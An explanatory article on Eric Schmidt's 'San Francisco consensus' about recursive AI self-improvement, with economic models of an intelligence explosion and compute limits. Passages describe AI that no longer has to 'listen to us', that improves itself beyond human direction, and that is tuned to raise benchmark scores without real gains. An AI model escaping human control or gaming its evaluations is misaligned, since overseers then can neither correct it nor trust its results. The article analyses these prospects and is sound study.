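# Eric Schmidt's "San Francisco consensus" on imminent recursive self-improvement

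## What is the San Francisco consensus, and who named it?

"San Francisco consensus" is Eric Schmidt's name for a belief he heard from people who build AI in and around San Francisco. Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, introduced the phrase in April 2025. These people expect AI to match the most capable human minds within a few years, to take over more and more of the work of improving AI, and soon afterwards to become more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In December 2025, Schmidt described the belief in *The San Francisco Consensus*, a short essay for a Stanford collection, and gave several reasons to doubt it.

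Schmidt does not run an AI laboratory, and in these statements he is mostly reporting what others think, which he is well placed to know. The Milken Institute's *Eric Schmidt* recounts how Google grew from a startup into one of the world's most influential companies during his decade as chief executive and chairman. He later chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created. He held the second post when he discussed technological rivalry with China in the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021). In the same year he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit think tank that works to strengthen America's position in AI and other technologies. SCSP is relevant here because it tries to persuade Washington to take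 AI seriously, and the audience for the phrase was in Washington. Since March 2025 Schmidt has also run Relativity Space, a rocket company.

### The talk of April 2025

Schmidt very probably made his remarks on the consensus at the AI+ Biotechnology Summit, which SCSP held with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the second week of April 2025, according to SCSP's *AI+ Biotechnology*. The notes to a podcast episode of 16 April, SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition* (2025), place his conversation at "last week's" summit. A partial transcript of the remarks, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, is dated 11 April and credits SCSP. The journalist Noor Al-Sibai, in *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control*, reported the same words from a recent summit that SCSP had co-hosted. RealClearBooks' *AI and the Myth of the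 Machine* (2026) describes what seems to be the same event as a technology policy conference of 600 people in downtown Washington.

Schmidt began by telling the audience that the industry believed AI programmers would replace the vast majority of human programmers within a year, and that AI would by then do mathematics at the level of the best graduate students. He singled out these two skills because, he said, they are the basis of "our whole digital world". Research groups at OpenAI and Anthropic were already claiming that computers generated around 10 to 20 per cent of the code in their research programmes. Schmidt called this recursive self-improvement, the technical term for AI helping to make better AI.

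Schmidt also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker and politician, would arrive within three to five years. The computers would meanwhile be improving themselves and learning to plan, until "they don't have to listen to us anymore". He called that stage superintelligence, meaning machines "smarter than the sum of humans". The consensus expected it "within six years, just based on scaling", that is, through the continued growth of models and the computing power behind them. Counted from April 2025, AGI would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2030, and superintelligence by spring 2031, at most three years after AGI and perhaps only one.

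Schmidt said, half-jokingly, that he called this the San Francisco consensus because everyone who believed it was in San Francisco, adding, "It may be in the water." Al-Sibai, in the same spirit, acknowledged that the six-year date could well be a Silicon Valley mirage.

Schmidt gave the dates with phrases such as "we believe, as an industry" and "this is the theory", but he spoke for himself, and more seriously, about the consequences. He said that building such systems would take an enormous amount of power, that society had no language for their arrival, and that events were outrunning democracy and law. He thought AI was "underhyped" because people did not grasp what it would mean to have intelligence at this level that was "largely free". Al-Sibai objected to the last point, writing that whoever reaches AGI first will guard it closely, so nobody should count on a free utopian assistant.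 If she is right, cheap intelligence for all is less likely, but Schmidt's warning about unprepared institutions still applies. It is, if anything, more serious, since a closely held superintelligence would put great power in a few hands.

It is unclear from the talk whether Schmidt's date depends on self-improvement. He described machines that improve themselves on the way to superintelligence, but said the date was "just based on scaling." If scaling is enough, self-improvement could only bring the date forward. But if the date already depends on self-improvement, the forecast is a good deal more fragile, because more has to go right than "just based on scaling" suggests.

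### What the terms mean

Schmidt uses most of the words in the forecast differently from their common meaning, and the difference affects how bold the forecast is.

AGI usually means AI that matches humans across all intellectual work. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in 2025 that a system with all human cognitive capabilities was probably three to five years away. His remark appears in a blog post by the former IBM executive Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Schmidt gave the same timeline in April, but for a higher bar. An AI system could do the job of nearly any office worker and still fall well short of his definition of AGI. No one person is the best mathematician, the best physicist and the best novelist alive, so a system that met Schmidt's definition would exceed every individual in breadth.

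Definitions of superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, also vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word familiar, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Schmidt compares it with all humans together. That sounds stricter, but it is hard to say how much, because nobody has a rule for combining the abilities of many minds. His definition could mean a single system able to solve any problem that any group of people could solve, or a very large number of AGIs working in parallel, with a combined output greater than that of the world's scientists and engineers. The second would require far less new science.

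Scaling laws are measured regularities in how AI models improve with size. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a text, and engineers can measure how far its predictions miss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that this error falls along a smooth curve as the model gets larger, as it trains on more text and as its makers spend more compute, meaning the computing power that goes into training. For compute, the relation was roughly

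L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the error and C the compute. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. Later work revised the figures and kept the general shape.

The curve gives developers a reason to keep spending, since a bigger model will predictably be somewhat better, but each further step costs a multiple of the last. This is why Schmidt's talk went straight from superintelligence to electric power. The law describes only prediction error, so it doesn't show when a model will be able to run a laboratory or outthink a physicist. Developers expect more useful abilities to appear as the error falls, but they are extrapolating from earlier models, and the law doesn't imply this.

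Schmidt is least consistent in how he uses the term "recursive self-improvement". In April 2025 he applied it to AI that wrote a tenth or a fifth of a laboratory's code. In December, at the Harvard Kennedy School, he used a much stricter definition. Self-improvement "is when it's learning on its own", he said, adding that this was not true today, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). Self-improvement had therefore begun by the spring of 2025 under his first definition, but had not begun by the end of that year under his second. When AI drafts code for researchers who choose the projects and judge the results, improvement still depends on the researchers. Schmidt's December definition requires a system that no longer needs them to tell it what to learn.

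Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article in which he had used another term for a similar idea. He wrote of systems becoming "scale-free", meaning that they could train themselves on data they generated. Despite the label, such systems would still need a great deal of compute, but the supply of human writing would no longer limit what they could learn.

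### The essay of December 2025

The fullest statement of the consensus is Schmidt's essay in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), a collection of 21 essays on the economics of "transformative AI" published on 11 December 2025. It is one of the volume's short "vision essays", according to the press release, Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025). The finance chief of OpenAI, a computer scientist at MIT and a venture capitalist wrote the others. The vision essays were meant to sketch where the technology might go and what it might disrupt.

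Economists and policy people like the term "transformative AI" because it is defined by its effects. The volume's editors, whom Wladawsky-Berger quotes at length, use it to mean AI that brings an economic transformation comparable to the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time. Wladawsky-Berger points out that the term is attractive because AI could have such an effect without ever reaching human-level cognition. But the editors also require intelligence that surpasses the most capable humans across multiple fields, which is close to what Schmidt called AGI in April. In the essay, Schmidt defines transformative AI more loosely, as systems that can outdo humans at many tasks, and treats AGI as the more ambitious concept.

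Schmidt writes that an outsider who followed the debates in Silicon Valley could be forgiven for thinking that the AI community does not know what it is talking about. Its "doomers" fear that AI may destroy humanity, while its "accelerationists" want to build faster. Its leading thinkers disagree over whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use or keep them closed, over the value of regulation, and over what AI means for deterrence between states. But he finds that most of the people who lead AI development agree on "at least three central premises".

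One is faith in scaling laws, the belief that ever-larger models can keep driving rapid progress. To show how much money depends on this, the volume's editors compare AI investment with the Apollo programme, which ran for more than a decade and cost about $180 billion in today's money. They estimate that American private investment in AI is roughly as much in a single year.

Another premise is that progress will be fast. Schmidt writes that many experts now expect superintelligence within two to five years, or between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, counting from the essay's date. In April he had reported an upper limit of six years. His dates varied between appearances. In July 2025, according to RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, he told an audience that the consensus was that the world would change in about three years, but that he expected it to take six.

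The remaining premise is that transformative AI will bring humanity unprecedented benefits. Schmidt mentions the "hockey-stick graphs", which run flat and then shoot upward, in which believers promise exponential gains in science, financial returns and human progress generally. He writes, "I call this set of overlapping views the San Francisco Consensus."

This last premise makes the essay more optimistic than Schmidt's earlier account. In the Washington talk that RealClearBooks describes, he included the danger of human extinction in the consensus, saying that humanity had to pass through an "eye of the needle" without killing itself to reach the "promised land of AI". The essay treats only the promise as common ground and lists the size of the danger among the things experts dispute. The two versions are compatible if the shared belief is that the benefits would be enormous provided the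 transition goes well, but they include different people. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 and expects it to be a catastrophe accepts scaling and the short timelines as firmly as any enthusiast, but is outside the consensus, or at its edge, under the essay's definition.

Self-improvement, which was central to the April talk, is also missing from the premises. Schmidt introduces it later, as something that matters if the premises hold.

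Schmidt describes a consensus as a set of beliefs shared by most of the experts, in this case technologists, scientists and entrepreneurs. He compares it with two earlier consensuses in economics. For some decades after the Second World War, governments and economists broadly followed John Maynard Keynes in holding that the state should manage demand to keep employment high. The later Washington consensus favoured balanced budgets, free trade and privatisation, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed those policies on developing countries. The economist John Williamson coined that phrase in 1989 for what he thought Washington's institutions agreed on, and Schmidt coined his similar phrase for San Francisco in 2025. In Schmidt's view, such periods have always combined observable truth with underlying ideological commitments, and a belief is not true just because it is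 widely shared.

By that formula, the three premises are not equally well supported. The scaling curves come closest to observable truth, because engineers have measured them repeatedly. The dates are projected from those curves and the pace of recent models. The claim of unprecedented benefits is mostly conviction, because the benefits depend on who controls the systems and what people do with them, which training curves don't measure. The two economic cases are a fair warning. Both doctrines contained a good deal of sound economics, but lost much of their authority when policies based on them ran into conditions their supporters had not foreseen. The Keynesians faced high inflation together with high unemployment in the 1970s, and the Washington consensus was followed by disappointing growth and financial crises in several reforming countries.

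Schmidt's example of a failed consensus comes from Silicon Valley itself. He writes that many people there were too optimistic through the 2000s about what the internet would do to society, and that disinformation, the use of the internet as a weapon and a mental health crisis have since damaged that vision. He ran Google for almost all of that decade, so he is including himself. But the optimists were largely right that the internet would spread fast and change nearly everything. They were wrong about how good the change would be. If the parallel holds, it is a reason to distrust the promised benefits of AI, but a much weaker guide to whether scaling will continue or when superintelligence will come.

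Schmidt also describes doubts about the technology. He writes that the consensus is broadly accepted in Silicon Valley, but by no means universally. Some leading thinkers hold that today's large language models offer no plausible path to transformative AI, let alone AGI. If they are right, scaling up those models will produce only better language models, and the predicted dates lose their basis. He recalls the investor Peter Thiel's complaint about technological stagnation, that people wanted flying cars and got 140 characters, the old length limit of a Twitter message. Schmidt suggests it remains to be seen whether AI will deliver the flying cars or only 140-character recipes in the style of Emily Dickinson.

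Schmidt also does not claim that the belief has spread to the AI community worldwide. Many people in Europe are more sceptical, both about what AI will do for society and about how fast it will advance. He had written elsewhere that China has been less focused on AGI and more on putting AI to practical use across many fields. Californian developers may foresee AI's progress better because they work with the most advanced systems, or they may share one another's assumptions because they work in the same few companies and raise money by predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon. Schmidt hinted at the second explanation with his joke about the water.

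He then argues in the essay that if the consensus is true and AI proves transformative, the next few years will be decisive. His reason, which was also central to the April talk, is that many experts expect AI systems to begin improving their own abilities without human help. They expect this to result in an intelligence explosion, in which machine ability rises faster and faster because each improvement makes the next one easier.

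## How is self-improvement supposed to lead to superintelligence?

In Schmidt's account, AI systems reach that explosion by acquiring a series of abilities until they can do the work of the people who build them. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2025, he named three that he thought were already changing the field: language, agents and reasoning. Sadki's *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* reports the talk with Schmidt's own examples.

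Language matters because people can give computers instructions in ordinary words instead of writing programs, and one AI system can hand work to another in the same way. An agent adds memory and the ability to act. Schmidt's formula was "language in, memory in, language out", and his example was building a second house in California. One agent finds the land, others check the planning rules, design the building and choose the contractor, and another sues the contractor when the house doesn't work. He said every business and government runs on sequences of tasks like this. Reasoning lets a system work through a problem in many steps and go back when a step fails. By Schmidt's account, it uses many thousands of times more computing power than a traditional search.

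A system with all three abilities can take a goal, divide it into tasks, try something, look at the result and try again. Much of AI research works this way, and researchers do most of it at a computer.

### A million extra researchers

In a March 2026 conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis at the Abundance Summit, Schmidt explained what would follow (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He asked the audience to picture a technology company with "a thousand fantastic AI researchers" that one day switches on an AI research agent. The agent is software, so the company can run as many copies as it has electricity for. The copies need no food, housing, pay or personnel department. Schmidt guessed there might be a million of them.

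AI laboratories judge their progress by test scores. Schmidt said those scores were already rising with human researchers and would rise much faster with a million AI agents added. "This is essentially a superintelligence moment," he said, and people in San Francisco expected it within two to three years. They thought machines would pull ahead because biology limits how fast people can learn. Schmidt was relaying their argument, and speaking for himself, he told the same audience that recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet".

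Electricity is a more serious limit than it sounds. In the same conversation, Schmidt said that a current AI chip draws about two kilowatts, that a standard new data centre draws about 400 megawatts, and that a gigawatt of capacity costs around $50 billion to equip. If each agent kept one chip busy, a million agents would need two gigawatts, or five such data centres with about $100 billion of equipment. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because one chip can serve several small agents and a large model needs several chips. But the company would still have to buy a great deal of hardware or divert it from other uses.

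### Why mathematics and software would move first

Schmidt expects AI to master some kinds of work long before others. He calls mathematics and programming "scale-free" and sees almost no limit there except electricity. In Paris he said that mathematicians at their chalkboards "just make stuff up all day". A computer can also invent problems and attempt proofs without anyone collecting data for it. Programmers have already published an enormous amount of code on sites such as GitHub, and programming languages have far fewer elements than human languages.

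Both fields also have a clear test of success, since a proof is either valid or not and a program either passes its tests or fails. A system can therefore make many attempts and learn from the ones that work, without a person marking each one. In March 2026, Schmidt described a programmer at a startup who writes a specification and a function to evaluate the result, starts the system at 7 p.m. and goes to bed. The work is finished by about 4 a.m. Schmidt estimated that it would have taken him ten programmers and six months at Google.

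He contrasted this with assembly work at Relativity Space, where workers climb inside the rocket, see what is wrong and use their judgement. He thinks robots will not be able to do this for a long time. He also pointed out that protein folding, which DeepMind took on after beating the best human players at the board game Go, suited AI because it had a defined end point.

Schmidt expects mathematics and programming to advance first. AI research consists largely of both, so those advances could also speed up AI itself. Tests can confirm that a training program runs or that a new model scores higher than the old one, but no quick test shows which experiments are worth running on the largest computers, or whether a higher score reflects real ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't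 carry over to real use. A million agents working to raise scores could do the same much faster.

In Paris, Schmidt also used mathematics to define superintelligence, describing a system that proves something in a way nobody can follow, even with all of humanity working on it together. People could still accept such a result because a computer can check each step of a formal proof. They could not check an economic policy or medical theory this way if it was beyond their understanding. The first superhuman results may well come in mathematics, but that would be little evidence of how soon superintelligence would arrive in fields without such checks.

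### From I. J. Good to a growth equation

The idea of an intelligence explosion dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

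Schmidt's illustration assumes less capable AI, with agents that only match good researchers but speed up progress because there are so many of them. Both arguments leave out how much better each generation would be and how long it would take to build. If every generation brought half the improvement of the one before, the total gain would approach a limit, so there would be no explosion.

Economists study this problem with an equation from the theory of economic growth, which Charles Jones developed in the 1990s. In its simplest form, it is

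dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

Here A is software efficiency, or how much AI ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. The left-hand side is how fast A is rising. R is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among many people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because those working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work.

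The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can improve software by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more research than the last, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from an AI model's training data and correcting a poor balance between the model's size and the amount of data, which are gains developers can make only once.

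In an ordinary laboratory, R grows when the company hires. Once agents do the research, R also depends on A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more agents. If R rises in proportion to A on fixed hardware, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ+λ). Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if φ+λ is above 1, and more time if it is below 1.

Schmidt's company goes from a thousand researchers to about a million, a thousandfold rise. If every agent is as good as the average human researcher there, progress becomes about 32 times as fast with λ at 0.5 (1,000^0.5) and less than six times as fast with λ at 0.25. Both figures assume that the agents never run short of compute for experiments.

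After that immediate jump, progress might speed up or slow down. With an illustrative φ of 0.7 and λ at 0.5, the exponents add up to 1.2, and each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. With λ at 0.25, they add up to 0.95, and each doubling takes about 3.5 per cent longer than the last.

Suppose also that efficiency was doubling every three months before the agents arrived, which is the rate *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) assumes for recent progress. With λ at 0.5, the doubling time falls at once to about three days and keeps shrinking, and after about three weeks the equation gives an infinite value, which is physically impossible. With λ at 0.25, there is no explosion, because the doubling time falls to 16 days and then slowly lengthens. A thousandfold gain in efficiency would still take only about six months, compared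 with two and a half years at the old pace.

### What researchers have estimated

Most researchers combine the two exponents into a single number, r = λ/(1−φ), which they call the returns to software research. As long as φ is below 1, r is greater than 1 exactly when φ + λ is. Each time the total amount of research done so far doubles, software efficiency doubles r times.

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, compiled published estimates of r. The central values range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and most have margins of error that extend below 1. The higher figure comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they acknowledge that this measure is weak. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields,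 such as residual connections, a technique that the designers of today's language models took from computer vision. Including more outside research might even raise r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate shows how much such numbers depend on judgement. They began with computer vision, where efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They doubled that figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raised it to about 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger computers to develop new methods for. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because they expect returns to worsen as software nears its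 limits, which gave 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each step is reasonable, but a modest change in almost any of them would move the result across the threshold.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation works at this scale. Jones designed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but in Schmidt's illustration that number grows a thousandfold at once. The equation also puts no hard limit on how much research people can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

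### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli uses Radford to make a different objection. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. This is implausible, which weakens Schmidt's illustration because it depends on the number of agents. If the agents write excellent code but choose poor research questions, having a million of them will not make up for those choices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves "research taste and vision" for later models to include. It also leaves open how to measure returns to research when growth is not steady, as would happen in an explosion.

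Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, Schmidt's million agents would finish their work and then wait for the thousand humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same compute over more tasks and gains no additional agents.

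To measure capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs humans. Tadepalli then credited a little under half of the trend to software and the rest to growing compute, and calculated a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

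The estimate for efficiency was much closer to the threshold. In logarithmic terms, efficiency had been growing by about 0.92 a year and the number of people at leading laboratories by about 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. At that ratio, doubling the research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. It has to become at least twice as efficient for progress to keep accelerating.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are too poor and come from past AI development. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is usually the bottleneck. It was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast it is improving accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Schmidt says the company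 can run as many agents as electricity allows, but in this model the chance of an explosion depends mostly on how quickly the same electricity can support more of them.

The model counts only the compute that runs the agents. It leaves out the compute for experiments and for training new models, which is the subject of the main dispute about software explosions.

### Whether compute would hold the agents back

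AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and that takes compute. The company in Schmidt's scenario would have a million new researchers but no new chips for their experiments. It might even have fewer chips for experiments than before, because running the agents would use some of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for an explosion depends on whether thinking can replace computing. Thinking can partly replace it, since clever researchers can choose better experiments or learn the same thing from smaller ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a lack of compute, and the condition is still that φ + λ exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, compute limits what any number of researchers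 can achieve, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. A φ above 1 would mean that ideas become easier to find as research goes on, so a constant human staff would already be enough for runaway progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

In the middle case, where σ is exactly 1, more thinking always helps but has less effect. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending, which would cut the effective λ to a third of its value. All their estimates of r would then fall below 1. In Schmidt's illustration, the immediate speed-up would fall from 32 times to about three with λ at 0.5, and from under six times to under two with λ at 0.25.

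Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first looked at how far the companies shifted towards compute as chips became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. This gave a σ of 2.58, so thinking and compute could easily replace each other. They then repeated the estimate, counting experiments close in size to the largest models instead of total compute. These experiments have risen in price faster than wages because the largest models have grown so much. This gave a σ of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra experiments.

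The two results imply opposite answers, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They acknowledge that this assumption practically fixes the number of large experiments and could make the second estimate badly wrong.

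Sceptics writing for Epoch AI had used a figure from American manufacturing, where σ between workers and machines is about 0.7. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculated that if AI research worked like manufacturing, software on the same hardware could never improve more than about six times as fast as today, however many researchers there were and however brilliant. By his formula, a thousandfold rise in research labour would already make progress about five times as fast. Other economic estimates give ceilings between 2 and 100 times. Davidson's formula gives research labour and compute equal weight. If compute counts for two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the ceiling of six falls to under three.

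Davidson finds these ceilings implausibly low. He argues that trillions of superintelligent researchers would surely find more than a sixfold speed-up by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and designing better algorithms. The factory estimates also come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of hiring more workers, not much smarter ones. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments.

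A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest models, which grow as algorithms improve. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest models have grown much faster than the total supply of compute, so the world has been able to run far fewer of these experiments, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is his strongest argument, because it relies on AI's own history. But the number of researchers and the total amount of compute were also growing rapidly, and either could have made up for the shortage, whereas only the number of researchers grows in Schmidt's illustration.

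Davidson thinks the true ceiling is at least about 30 times the present speed. With that ceiling, his formula implies that Schmidt's million agents would speed up research labour's output by about ten times, so compute would slow them from the start but not stop them.

Another difficulty, raised in Epoch AI's essay, is that some training improvements help large models far more than small ones. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design to reach the same performance in small training runs. In runs thirty times larger, it needed 26 times less. Extending the trend to the largest models of recent years gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, although this projects the results across five orders of magnitude. If the trend holds, much of the progress that researchers have credited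 to better software came from training larger models with a few good ideas, and agents limited to a fixed set of chips couldn't repeat that progress.

Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar finding from a University of Chicago research group: the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. But Epoch AI's essay attributes much of the recent progress to better training data, which agents might be able to produce without larger training runs.

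The Epoch AI essay leans against an explosion and Davidson takes the possibility more seriously, but their estimates are close. Davidson put the chance that AI could raise software efficiency about 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware at 10 to 40 per cent, while the Epoch AI essay put the chance of a gain of that size at about 15 per cent. Neither estimate is negligible, but both are far below the confidence that Schmidt describes in San Francisco.

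### From faster research to superintelligence

Davidson and Houlden come closest to putting numbers on the whole of Schmidt's story. Their simulations replace each researcher in a company with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. That multiplies research labour by 900, nearly the same as in Schmidt's illustration, but they count speed for more than numbers because extra researchers duplicate much of one another's work. With their median assumptions, the combination makes software progress about 15 times as fast. A thousandfold rise in numbers alone would make it only about eight times as fast, and Schmidt doesn't say how fast his agents think. After considering surveys of researchers and other evidence, Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 times for the speed-up, with a median of 8.

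Their model also limits how far software can improve, because no software could make a pocket calculator perform like a human expert. They guess that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after AI takes over the research, and they assume that returns shrink as it approaches that limit. They give about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than a year, and about 20 per cent for more than ten years of progress. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

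They also suggest that six years of such progress could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human and much more capable than any expert. The extrapolation is rough, but the result fits Schmidt's description of a superintelligence that exceeds all humans combined, at least in AI research.

The simulations begin when AI can already do all of the company's research, so they cannot show when that will happen. They also assume that the company never pauses to understand what its systems have built, check that they are safe or consider its legal risks. Schmidt's illustration doesn't mention such pauses either, and each would slow the agents to the speed of the people reviewing their work.

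## How far does Schmidt himself accept these dates?

Schmidt accepts much of this story but expects it to take longer. On both occasions when he gave his own estimate alongside San Francisco's, his was twice as long. At the Harvard Kennedy School on 1 December 2025, according to the news site The Sociable, he said that people in San Francisco would answer two years, and that "If you ask me, I double that to four years". He called both figures "really soon".

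The table lists the dates Schmidt has given since spring 2025. They refer to several different events, so only rows about the same event are comparable. The calendar years are counted from the date of each appearance.

| Occasion | Milestone | Date he ascribes to the consensus | His own date | Calendar years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington talk, April 2025 | AGI, as smart as the best human in each field | 3 to 5 years | None | Spring 2028 to spring 2030 |
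| Same talk | Superintelligence | Within 6 years | None | By spring 2031 |
| RAISE Summit, July 2025 | AI transforms the world | About 3 years | About 6 years | Consensus: mid-2028. Schmidt: mid-2031 |
| Riyadh, published November 2025 | Superintelligence | 3 to 4 years | "Longer than that" | Consensus: late 2028 to late 2029. Schmidt: after late 2029 |
| Harvard, 1 December 2025 | AI that learns on its own | 2 years | 4 years | Consensus: end of 2027. Schmidt: end of 2029 |
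| Stanford essay, December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2 to 5 years ("many experts") | None | End of 2027 to end of 2030 |
| Abundance Summit, March 2026 | A "superintelligence moment", once AI agents do AI research | 2 to 3 years | None | Spring 2028 to spring 2029 |
| Norges Bank podcast, October 2026 | AGI | 5 to 10 years (from unnamed "experts") | Unclear | Late 2031 to late 2036 |

Schmidt dated superintelligence in enough of his talks to compare the dates. The latest date he attributed to the consensus was spring 2031 in his first talk and spring 2029 in March 2026, with some movement back and forth in between. By his account, then, people in San Francisco had not pushed back their forecasts and may have moved them earlier. But he was reporting conversations, and he may have been talking to different people each time.

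Schmidt's two dates refer to different events, so the change from mid-2031 to the end of 2029 is not necessarily a revised forecast. At Harvard he gave the end of 2029 as the date when AI learns without being told what to learn. In Paris, according to RAISE Summit, he gave mid-2031 as the date for a transformation of the world, which could mean almost anything from widespread job losses to superintelligence. Sadki treats the same three and six years as the timeline of the consensus as a whole. Schmidt's dates are compatible if self-improvement arrives about a year and a half before the world has changed.

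The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, reported from the Harvard forum that Schmidt had labelled "his theory" the San Francisco consensus and now set the timeline at four years, which makes both the consensus and the date sound like his. The Sociable's longer quotation separates them. Four years was Schmidt's own figure, but the Crimson left out that he got it by doubling an estimate of two years.

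Schmidt discussed the timeline on stage in Riyadh with Diamandis and Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who runs the AI company World Labs. He said people in San Francisco "all basically think" superintelligence is three to four years away, but added, "I personally think it'll be longer than that" (Moonshots Podcast, *moonshots ep206 eric schmidt feifei li superintelligence transcript*, 2025). He gave no number of his own, though his usual doubling of the San Francisco estimate would have given late 2031 to late 2033.

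Schmidt doubles San Francisco's estimates, as an experienced manager does for a late project, so his dates are not independent evidence. If people in San Francisco changed their answer from two years to three, his would move from four to six, even if he had learned nothing new about the technology. Doubling works best when everyone knows the remaining steps and has only misjudged how long they will take, but Schmidt thinks one of the steps may be missing.

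### The missing breakthrough

Schmidt told the Riyadh audience that "real super intelligence" would probably need another algorithmic breakthrough, meaning a new method of learning, in addition to bigger computers. Li had just said that no AI, given all the modern data on how the stars move, could work out Newton's laws of motion. Schmidt gave a similar example, saying that today's computers, given all the knowledge that existed in 1902, could not invent relativity, which Einstein first published in 1905.

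He was giving a judgement and cited no experiment. A fair test would be hard to run, because very little text survives from before 1902 compared with what today's models are trained on, and a model trained on it would be weak for that reason alone.

He then explained that he thought today's systems, which can reason at length about a problem, were missing the ability to quickly feed what they have worked out back into themselves. A mathematician who proves something can base the next proof on it. A model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed while people use it. Its reasoning sits in a temporary working memory and becomes a lasting part of the model only if developers train on it later. Schmidt acknowledged that approximations exist. For instance, an agent can keep notes and read them before the next task.

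Schmidt thinks the larger gap is a particular kind of creativity. Very creative people are often experts in one field who suspect that a mechanism they know from it will solve a problem in another. He said AI still had to learn to do this, and he called the difficulty by its technical name, the "non-stationarity of objectives".

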